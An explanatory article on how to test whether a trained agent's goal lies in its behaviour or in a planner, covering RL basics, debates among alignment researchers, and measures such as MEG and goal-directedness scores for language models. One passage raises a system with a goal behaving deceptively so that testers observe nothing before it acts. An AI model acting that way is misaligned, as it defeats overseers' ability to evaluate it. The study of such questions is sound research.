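# How to test whether a trained agent's goal lies in its behaviour or in its planner

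## Policies, planners and what it means to remove one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Trained agents often behave as if they had goals, such as winning at chess or keeping a robot's battery from running down. It is less clear what such a goal consists of. It may be just a pattern in the behaviour, in which case an agent acting from a list of stored responses could have a goal as fully as any other agent. Or it may belong to a planner, a process that picks actions by predicting and comparing their consequences, in which case an agent without a planner only appears to have a goal. The two views lead to different expectations about what the agent will do when its circumstances change. Psychologists, engineers and AI researchers have devised tests that bear on the choice between them.

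### The parts of an agent

As an example, an agent manages a battery whose charge runs from 0 to 100 and falls by 1 at every step. At each step the agent can wait, which takes the charge from c to c − 1, or recharge, which adds 5 and so takes it from c to c + 4. The current charge is the *state* of this environment. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. It can be anything from a simple list to a large neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of one fixed choice.

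Training requires a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step and that the training method is designed to increase over time. The designer of a battery agent might award 1 point for every step that ends with the charge between 47 and 53, and 0 otherwise. After training, the policy runs without the reward, which is one reason why looking up an agent's reward isn't enough to determine its goal.

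A *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead. For a state s and a given policy, it is the expected sum V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], where R₁, R₂, … are the future rewards and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that keeps the charge inside the rewarded band forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the charge starts at 40, the first recharge brings it only to 44 and earns nothing. The second brings it to 48 and earns 1, as does every later step, so the value of 40 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected sum for taking action a now and following the policy afterwards.

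An *environment model* gives the next state for any state and action. For the battery, it consists of the two rules above, c − 1 and c + 4. A planner can use such a model to work out where each action leads, one or more steps ahead, and choose accordingly. An agent that looks up action values in a table is not planning, even though it also compares numbers before it acts. It learned those values in training, and when it chooses, it does not work out which state each action would lead to.

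Model-based methods use a model of the environment, which is either written by the designer or learned by the agent. Some use the model to plan when the agent has to choose an action. Others use it only during training, such as to generate simulated practice, and the agent then acts from the stored results. Model-free methods adjust the policy or the value function from experience alone.

### An exchange about model-based learning

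In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, the question arose over what "goal-directed" means. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the safety researcher Rohin Shah compared two tic-tac-toe players. One runs minimax, which works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a giant table. Both make the same moves, yet the minimax player seems more driven by a goal. Shah attributed this to a difference in how the two would generalize. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input, while the table player keeps building lines and loses.

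Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, then came across a textbook passage that paired model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with what psychologists call habits (actions that a situation triggers regardless of what their outcome is now worth). In the post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), Shimi asked whether this distinction was the same as Shah's, and concluded that the two were linked without deciding whether they were the same. If being goal-directed were the same as being model-based, testing for a goal would be easy, because one could ask the designers whether they had built in a model.

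Shah replied in the comments on Shimi's post that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, since they search a model for actions that earn high reward, but that powerful model-free agents usually are too. Shah's examples were OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero without its search procedure. Shah also gave the example of an agent that gets through simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall. It is hard to find a model in that agent, but it still seemed to Shah "somewhat goal-directed". Shimi objected that an agent that had *learned* this rule would presumably have inferred it from a learned model of mazes, but Shah had meant a hard-coded rule. Shah held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, while granting that other researchers make a sharper distinction and think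 general intelligence requires search.

This argument rests on intuitions about the agents, and people with different intuitions about the wall-follower need not accept it. Still, the examples make the simple equation hard to defend. They are also less alike than Shah's list suggests, because AlphaZero without its search is a questionable example of a model-free agent.

### Three things that "model-free" can mean

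AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search that simulates continuations of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that training adjusts the network to predict the game's result and to match the search's move probabilities as closely as possible. If the search is removed after training, the remaining network has no explicit model of the game, although its training used one throughout.

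"Model-free" can describe how an agent was trained, or it can mean that the finished system has no separate environment model when it runs. In a stronger sense, it means that nothing in the agent's computation predicts the consequences of its actions. Neither the training method nor the design settles whether an agent is model-free in this stronger sense.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) encountered this gap with a recurrent network that had no model and no built-in structure for planning, yet did very well at puzzles that seem to demand foresight. They observed that most definitions of planning cover the mechanism of looking ahead but not the foresight that results, and asked how to describe a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They measured planning from the agent's behaviour, by whether it copes with new layouts,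 learns from modest amounts of data and does better with extra computing time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) kept the focus on mechanism and dropped only the requirement of an explicit model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method, and acts under their influence. By that standard, they found a planner inside a network of the kind Guez and colleagues had built.

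Related work on "world models" is easy to overinterpret. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which researchers can recover from the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random.

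The variety of goals matters. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn action values, and shows what can go wrong with a single goal. In a maze where only reaching the exit earns reward, the best achievable value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the distance to the exit. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so you can't tell from the values alone which of them a move leads to. The battery example has the same problem. A policy of recharging whenever the charge is below 50 would work equally well if recharging added 3 instead of 5, so you can't tell from the policy how much recharging adds.

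In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used a standard model-free method to train an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. They then edited game states one detail at a time to see how the estimated value changed. Collecting a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of the test cases the agent's network gave a higher value to a state with both diamond and pickaxe than to any version that lacked one or both. That is good evidence that the network has learned this rule. But in this training method the value function is used to improve the policy, not to choose moves, so the result does not show that the agent compares possible futures when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that people use "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count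 as containing one, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the policy plans with it.

The labels "model-free" and "model-based" also don't cover every case. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned how to learn in small grid worlds. Its strategy showed no signs of stored values or path planning. It seems safest to use "model-free" only for how an agent was designed and trained, and to investigate separately what its network computes.

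### Planning scaffolds and learned planners

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent's goal survives without planning. What the experiment involves depends on where the planner is.

AlphaZero's tree search is a *planning scaffold*, a planner that sits outside the trained network. It simulates hundreds of continuations from the current position. The rules of chess determine each new position, and the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. To remove the search, the operator skips the simulations and plays the move the network rates most probable, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports AlphaZero's tournament rating on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, as 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 with the search removed.

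The comparison also includes another version without search, which plays from the network's estimates of who is winning and reached a rating of 1992. This version still plans one move ahead. The estimates apply to positions, so the program has to generate the position that follows each legal move and then compare the estimates. The version with no planner at all is the one rated 1777.

A *learned planner* is a planning process that training has produced inside the network's weights. Researchers can't simply switch it off. The weights used for prediction may also be used to recognize the pieces and choose the move, so researchers have to locate the relevant part of the computation before disabling or altering it, and they may damage something else in the attempt.

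Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, normally plays with tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that its network also looks ahead internally. The same paper notes that a bot using only a Leela network's move probabilities has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess. The bot still plays as if to win, so its goal, whatever that consists in, evidently does not need the tree search. The goal might still need planning, because switching off the tree search leaves any look-ahead in the network intact.

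Removing a planner also cannot undo its effect on training. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, and trained a network to predict the evaluations. Without using search, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network cannot simply be repeating remembered answers. One could say that it has adopted Stockfish's goal of winning, or that it has learned very well what a player with that goal would do. Guez and colleagues raised the same puzzle about emulation, but for an imagined network.

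### Three chargers

With the battery the puzzle becomes small enough to work through by hand. Three agents keep the charge near a *set point* of 50.

The planning charger stores the number 50 and the two rules of the environment model. At each step it predicts the charge after waiting and after recharging, and picks the action whose predicted charge is closer to 50. The table charger has 101 learned entries, one for each charge level from 0 to 100. The entries below 50 are "recharge" and the rest are "wait". It stores no target; the entries just change at 50. The timed charger recharges every fifth step and senses nothing.

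All three chargers start at 50, and the timed charger's clock is set so that it first recharges on the third step. The planning charger compares 49, its charge if it waits, with 54, its charge if it recharges, and waits. At 49 it compares 48 with 53 and waits again, because 48 is two points from the set point and 53 is three. At 48 it compares 47 with 52 and recharges. The table charger recharges one step earlier, when its charge reaches 49.

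| Charge after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning charger | 50 | 49 | 48 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 52 |
| Table charger | 50 | 49 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 52 |
| Timed charger | 50 | 49 | 48 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 52 |

Five steps drain 5 points and one recharge restores them, so each sequence repeats as long as nothing interferes. The table charger stays between 49 and 53. The planning charger and the timed charger stay between 48 and 52 and act identically at every step, so an observer with only this record could not tell the planning charger, which has a target and a model, from the timed charger, which only follows a clock.

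The planning charger and the table charger also have nearly identical policies, which disagree only at charge level 49. If that entry were changed to "wait", the table would reproduce the planner's choice everywhere. Engineers deliberately make this kind of conversion. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly solves an optimization problem over the predicted future of the system it steers. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024), which applies the technique to the orientation of satellites, describes a variant that solves the problem in advance for every region of the state space and stores the resulting control rules in a lookup table. The onboard controller then only has to find the right region and apply its rule, so no planner is running, even though a planner produced every entry in the table.

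LessWrong's wiki page *Goal-Directedness* would attribute the goal of keeping the charge at 50 to at least two of the three chargers. The planning charger qualifies because it represents the state it aims for, and the table charger qualifies "implicitly", because its policy makes the environment settle there. Not everyone would agree, because views differ on what a goal is. If a goal is a pattern in what an agent does across a range of circumstances, the table charger has this goal as much as the planning charger does. If a goal belongs to the process that selects the actions, only the planning charger has it, because it stores the value 50 and uses it in comparisons. If having a goal depends partly on what an observer assumes, even the timed charger might count for someone who has only watched it undisturbed. A tester cannot decide between these views from the record of charges, and has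 to intervene by draining the battery to 30, making 50 the wrong level to hold, swapping in a battery that charges at a different rate, removing the prediction step, or opening the agent up to see what it stores.

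## The view that a goal is a pattern in behaviour

On one view, an agent has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does, across the range of situations it could meet, by assuming it has that goal. How the agent produces the behaviour does not affect whether it has the goal. On this view, the table charger has the goal of holding the charge at 50, because assuming that goal lets us predict its action correctly at almost every charge level.

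### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the parts work as their designer intended, as when an engineer treats a circuit as logic gates and ignores the voltages. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. For Dennett, moving from one stance to the next is worthwhile if it makes predictions more accurate or easier to reach. Hardly anyone can predict the moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will play against an amateur, but assuming that he wants to win is enough to predict the result.

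Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. This fits ordinary practice, since people attributed goals to each other successfully for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about brains.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses examples to show where the intentional stance helps. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Dennett's thermostat is the simplest artifact for which the stance makes sense. It is a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions, and either is adequate. The table charger is borderline for the same reason.

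Dennett added that very little about a simple thermostat ties it to temperature. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could regulate speed. A system with richer senses and more varied behaviour is harder to repurpose this way because it would detect the change and respond to it, so an observer has less freedom in saying what its beliefs and desires are about.

The third example from Orseau and colleagues is AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. It contained a network that proposed moves and played at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. On Dennett's view, then, AlphaGo still has the goal of winning when the search is switched off, though it may play less well.

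### Shimi's argument and Wentworth's objection

Adam Shimi defended a behavioural definition of goal-directedness in 2020. Alignment researchers want to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer, and whether they could compete with fully goal-directed ones. Shimi argued that safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does, not on its internal structure. So if two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, the concept would lead to different predictions about systems that are equally safe and equally competitive. Shimi concluded that two systems that behave the same way in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other has a little person inside.

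Shimi pointed out that the argument also needs the premise that different degrees of goal-directedness predict different degrees of safety or competitiveness. Without it, two equally safe systems could differ in goal-directedness without contradiction.

In Shimi's view, a system's internal structure helps to compute its goal-directedness but does not define it. No one can observe a system in every possible environment, so in practice researchers have to work out from its code or network how it would behave.

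John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the conclusion does not follow. Goals are among the causes of behaviour, and a cause can predict its effect without being defined by it. Similarly, a house's comfort depends only on its air temperature, and a working boiler predicts comfort well, but it would be a mistake to define a working boiler as whatever goes with warm air, because the sun can warm a house too.

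Wentworth also rejected the premise about prediction, arguing that an AI could be dangerous without pursuing any goal. Like nuclear weapons, it could make large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop them. Wentworth also thought that Shimi had started from the wrong questions. Because alignment aims at AI that does what humans want, Wentworth argued, the most important goals to understand are human ones, and it is much less clear that a definition of human wants should refer only to behaviour. Wentworth remained open to a behavioural definition but thought that Shimi's arguments gave it no significant support.

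Another commenter compared goal-directedness to anger. Angry people often imagine punching someone without doing it, and people who aren't angry can pretend to be, so a purely behavioural definition of anger would miss a good deal. Shimi answered that if we only want to know whether someone will throw a punch, and we know everything that person would do in every situation, the difference between real and perfectly feigned anger doesn't matter. The commenter thought such cases were too unlikely to base a concept on, because two generally intelligent systems with exactly the same behaviour would probably have very similar cognition, except in the case of infinite lookup tables.

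Shimi conceded that the argument from equal safety to equal goal-directedness "probably fails", and that Wentworth was right on everything except the choice of starting questions. Shimi still wanted to call two systems with the same complete behaviour equally goal-directed, but admitted to having no conclusive argument for it. Shimi proposed trying to build a behavioural definition to see whether the attempt failed.

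About a year later Shimi restated the position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. Shimi now argued that people who talk about goal-directedness care about a certain range of behaviours, some of them dangerous, and that researchers need to know what belongs in that range. Even someone who prefers a structural definition needs to know this, because a structure matters only if it makes the system behave in the relevant way. Shimi also rejected behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology can do without mental states. Dennett's method does attribute beliefs and desires, based on behaviour and circumstances. Shimi thought the position would fail if nobody could describe the range of behaviours precisely.

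This version is easier to defend, mainly because it claims less. It is compatible with Wentworth's point that goals cause behaviour. A commenter raised a harder problem, that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way to deceive its observers. Shimi's first reaction was that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That protects the definition, which covers everything the system would ever do, but it doesn't help a tester whose observations end before the system acts on its goal.

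Part of the disagreement may be about whether "goal-directed" should describe an agent's behaviour or its mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates the distinction with an example from computer science. A deterministic machine has only one possible next step in each situation, while a nondeterministic machine can have several. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism. Likewise, a table that reproduces a planner's choices could be goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

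### Purpose without planning

Lawyers also need an account of purpose, sometimes before a theory of the mind is available. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a trained policy can act with intent although it does not plan. They draw on the popular division of human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2, though they warn that psychologists dispute it. Much of what people do intentionally, they do quickly and without deliberating. A model-free agent likewise recognizes a situation and responds as it has learned to from experience.

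According to the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent, a person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want the outcome, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't mention a plan. For a trained agent, a reward for the outcome could stand in for the want. If training made an action more probable because the action tended to produce the outcome, that history could stand in for the belief and its influence on the choice.

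Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, so they turn to another of Duff's formulations, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure should the effect not occur. For agents with a value function, they suggest a test based on disappointment. Suppose a battery agent has learned the values of a policy that recharges below 50, with the reward and discount factor from the earlier example. At a charge of 39 it recharges, which should take it to 43, a state with a value of 10. If the charger is unplugged, the charge drops to 38, which has a value of only 8.1. The failure shows up in the agent's own value estimates, and the agent did not have to predict anything when it chose the action.

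This is a good reply to anyone who thinks purpose without planning makes no sense. It is less helpful to the strict behavioural view, because the disappointment shows up in the agent's internal estimates and not necessarily in what it does. Ashton and Franklin also conclude that a model-free agent may count as acting intentionally only when considered together with the environment that trained it. If so, a table that an engineer typed in might lack the intent of an identical trained table. Shimi's principle that the same behaviour means the same goal would rule that out.

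### What a definition has to get right

In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals, and drew from it five tests for a definition of goal-directedness:

- The definition must restrict what counts as a goal, and must not admit every possible utility function.
- Assuming the goal should help to predict the system, and its advantage over a mechanical explanation should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed.
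- More goal-directed systems should generalize better, adapting their behaviour when the environment changes.
- They should take account of consequences over longer periods.
- They need only a minimal ability to reach the goal, but they should pursue it more efficiently the more goal-directed they are.

The requirement about long periods comes almost entirely from alignment researchers, who worry about systems with long-term plans. Dennett's theory doesn't need it, and a thermostat wouldn't meet it. The remark about ability explains why a weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one. It also separates goal-directedness from Alex Flint's notion of an optimizing system, which must succeed in steering its surroundings towards a small set of target states.

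The reviewers found that the intentional stance does well on explanation and generalization but offers little account of what a goal is. Their main concern was its vagueness, since Dennett never specifies how much better the prediction has to be, or by what measure. People judge this poorly by intuition. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, picked out keywords and turned users' statements into questions. Users quickly became attached to it, although a few simple rules were enough to predict everything it did.

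Rohin Shah has argued that every system maximizes some *utility function*, meaning that it acts to make as high as possible a number that the function assigns to each outcome. The timed charger, which recharges on every fifth step, maximizes a function that is 1 for any history in which it recharges on exactly those steps and 0 for every other history. A stone maximizes a function that is 1 as long as the stone does whatever it in fact does. Suppose we made the stance precise by replacing desires with a utility function and saying that a system has a goal if it maximizes one. Every system would then have a goal, so saying that a system has one would give no information about it.

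One remedy is to require the utility function to be simple. The function for the timed charger copies out its schedule, so it is no shorter than the mechanical description and predicts no better. Another remedy is to allow only utility functions over states of the world, not over the agent's own actions. The formal measures that follow use versions of both.

### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the function that it tries to maximize. An observer starts out giving each type of explanation a probability of one half, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

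P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed actions over all the agents considered, and D is the same average over all the devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device or an agent. A device has a preferred move for each of 24 possible situations, which depend on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it, with an unknown error rate. The researchers chose the triangle's moves and calculated how well each type of explanation accounted for them. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

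| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

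For the direct route, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route is also attributed to an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by merely reacting to walls. This agrees with the idea that having a goal requires only modest competence.

The calculation does not depend on how the triangle picks its moves, so it treats a planner and a lookup table alike if they make the same moves. But its result does depend on which candidates the observer lists. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the list included agents that can change their goal, the agent explanation scored 30.3 and the device explanation 64.5, where lower is better. Without those agents, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation. The calculation also has no category for "neither", so it classes random movement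 as probably a device, although both explanations predict it badly.

The wall-following agent that Shah found somewhat goal-directed resembles the triangle that turns at walls, for which the test strongly favours the device explanation. This result counts less against Shah than it seems to, because leaving a maze was not among the four goals. The result also depends on the priors. If the list of devices includes every possible program, it includes programs that imitate agents, and redescribing any agent as a device adds only a fixed amount to the description's length. Penalizing slow programs reduces that problem, but Orseau and colleagues note that it could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest a compensating penalty for agents.

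### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses pure chance as the comparison, which removes the need to list devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by guessing at random.

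An agent might pursue U well or badly, so the calculation starts with a whole family of model policies. For each average utility that is possible in the environment, the family contains the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as it can be. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This avoids building in any assumption about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. Each model policy then gets a score, the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actions the agent really took. The best score in the family, minus the score for random guessing, is the MEG of the agent's policy π:

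MEG(π) = max over p of E[ Σₜ ( ln p(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ) ) ]

In this formula p ranges over the model policies, aₜ is the agent's action at decision t, sₜ is the information it had, and nₜ is the number of actions it could choose from. E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

MacDermott and colleagues work through a case with a single choice. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or on the right with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

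p(a | s) = exp(β·U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over the available actions a′, and β sets the level of skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better action becomes nearly certain.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model policy does the same, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The MEG would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats if the mouse always went to the cheese, and 0 if it went there half the time.

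These numbers measure evidence. Each time the perfect mouse goes to the cheese, the odds of the cheese hypothesis against chance double, so ten trials multiply them by 1,024. If the other mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten trials, the odds rise by a factor of only about 7.

A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because its actions are just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues kept this convention for simplicity, but mention that one could give a negative sign to policies that do worse than chance. Without that sign, a high score means that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, and someone still has to check whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

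They prove that rescaling the utilities does not change the score, that random behaviour always scores 0, and that an agent cannot score above 0 for something it cannot influence. The highest possible score is the sum of ln nₜ over all the decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores, and raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

In the experiments, an agent crosses a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers made more of the agent's moves random, MEG fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four. The policies were still optimal, but their MEG for the official reward fell, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when many policies would succeed.

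The researchers also searched for the utility function over the grid squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and MEG measured this way stayed high. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained it better than the official one.

Searching for a utility function brings back the problem of triviality, and MEG avoids it only if the tester chooses the variables carefully. Any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. But if the tester leaves out the variable the agent cares about, a strongly goal-directed agent may score close to zero.

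The researchers also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some earlier state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. A tester therefore doesn't have to wait years to find signs of a long-term goal. However, the score can't be used to distinguish what the agent wants in itself from what it wants as a means.

MEG fits the behavioural view closely because its formula doesn't refer to how the policy computes its choices. A planner and a lookup table with the same policy must therefore get the same score. The planning charger and the timed charger have different policies, but they would also get the same score if the tester estimated it from the undisturbed record of charges and actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG reflects only the situations in which the agent is observed, so the score can change if those situations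 change. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from apparent ones, and that looking inside the network could help once the methods are good enough.

### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to tell these cases apart, and define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their measure is

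GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means that the agent used its capabilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a separate test shows that the mouse can tell where the cheese is only 80% of the time. Then its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If it turns out to have a perfect nose, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

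Finding R* is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break down into parts, tested language models on each part separately, and calculated how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had alone. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 towers, with errors drawn from that test, to find out what the model should have achieved.

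The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to do so while building the towers, and to do this without being told the heights. In the tasks that combined planning with building, an action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia had a 20% chance of appearing. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks.

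None of the models used its abilities fully in every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short at gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a tower without taking them. The tower was not the best available. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

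The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. It was also similar in most cases when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but did not bring its performance up to its measured abilities. Long transcripts can make language models less accurate, so the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the full task, which suggests that length alone did not cause the shortfall.

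All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method is of more lasting interest, but it assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. A model that can do every part but can't plan how to combine them would score low because it lacks planning ability, not effort. Everitt and colleagues judged from the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on the tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Planning is therefore hard to exclude even from a behavioural measure, because the tester has to decide whether to count it among the agent's capabilities.

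The score also concerns only the goal in the prompt. A model that took few measurements may have been pursuing another goal that its training encouraged, such as finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds tasks with several goals and controlled changes to the environment. It combines these with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity.

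### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test these measures on awkward cases, including a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to get cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, since every agent would count as perfectly directed towards things it cannot influence.

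By MacDermott and colleagues' theorem, the mouse's MEG for cheese is 0 in a grid without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it only shows that all behaviours are equally goal-directed in that grid. They are right that the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. MacDermott and colleagues regard MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. The defender of the behavioural view can add that the goal lies in what the mouse would do across many situations, including those with cheese, and not in a single episode. The way to test for it is then to put cheese in the grid and observe what the mouse does.

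That remedy is not available in the next case, where a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it moves. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that moves at random. If utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, both moves have the same utility, every model policy is random, and MEG is 0. However, a tester could also describe the outcome by the side from which the mouse enters. A mouse that always goes left would then score 0.69 for some utility function over sides. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how one chooses to model the situation, which they use to argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

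They consider whether the measure of Everitt and colleagues would do better, since it accounts for what the agent can achieve. They write that in theory it could, because the best achievable behaviour in these cases is so limited. The formula doesn't support this. If nothing the mouse does makes any difference, its actual result, the random result and the best possible result are all the same, so GD comes to 0 divided by 0. The measure is therefore undefined, which may be right when behaviour carries no information about the goal.

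On the view that goals are patterns in behaviour, the black hole is a problem only if the mouse could never be anywhere else. In another environment, where the mouse could avoid the hole, one mouse might head for it and another might run away, which is a difference in behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about detail are harder to answer this way. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or merely to have it. Each new environment that separates two of these goals leaves others that still fit everything the mouse has done.

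## The view that a goal belongs to the process that selects actions

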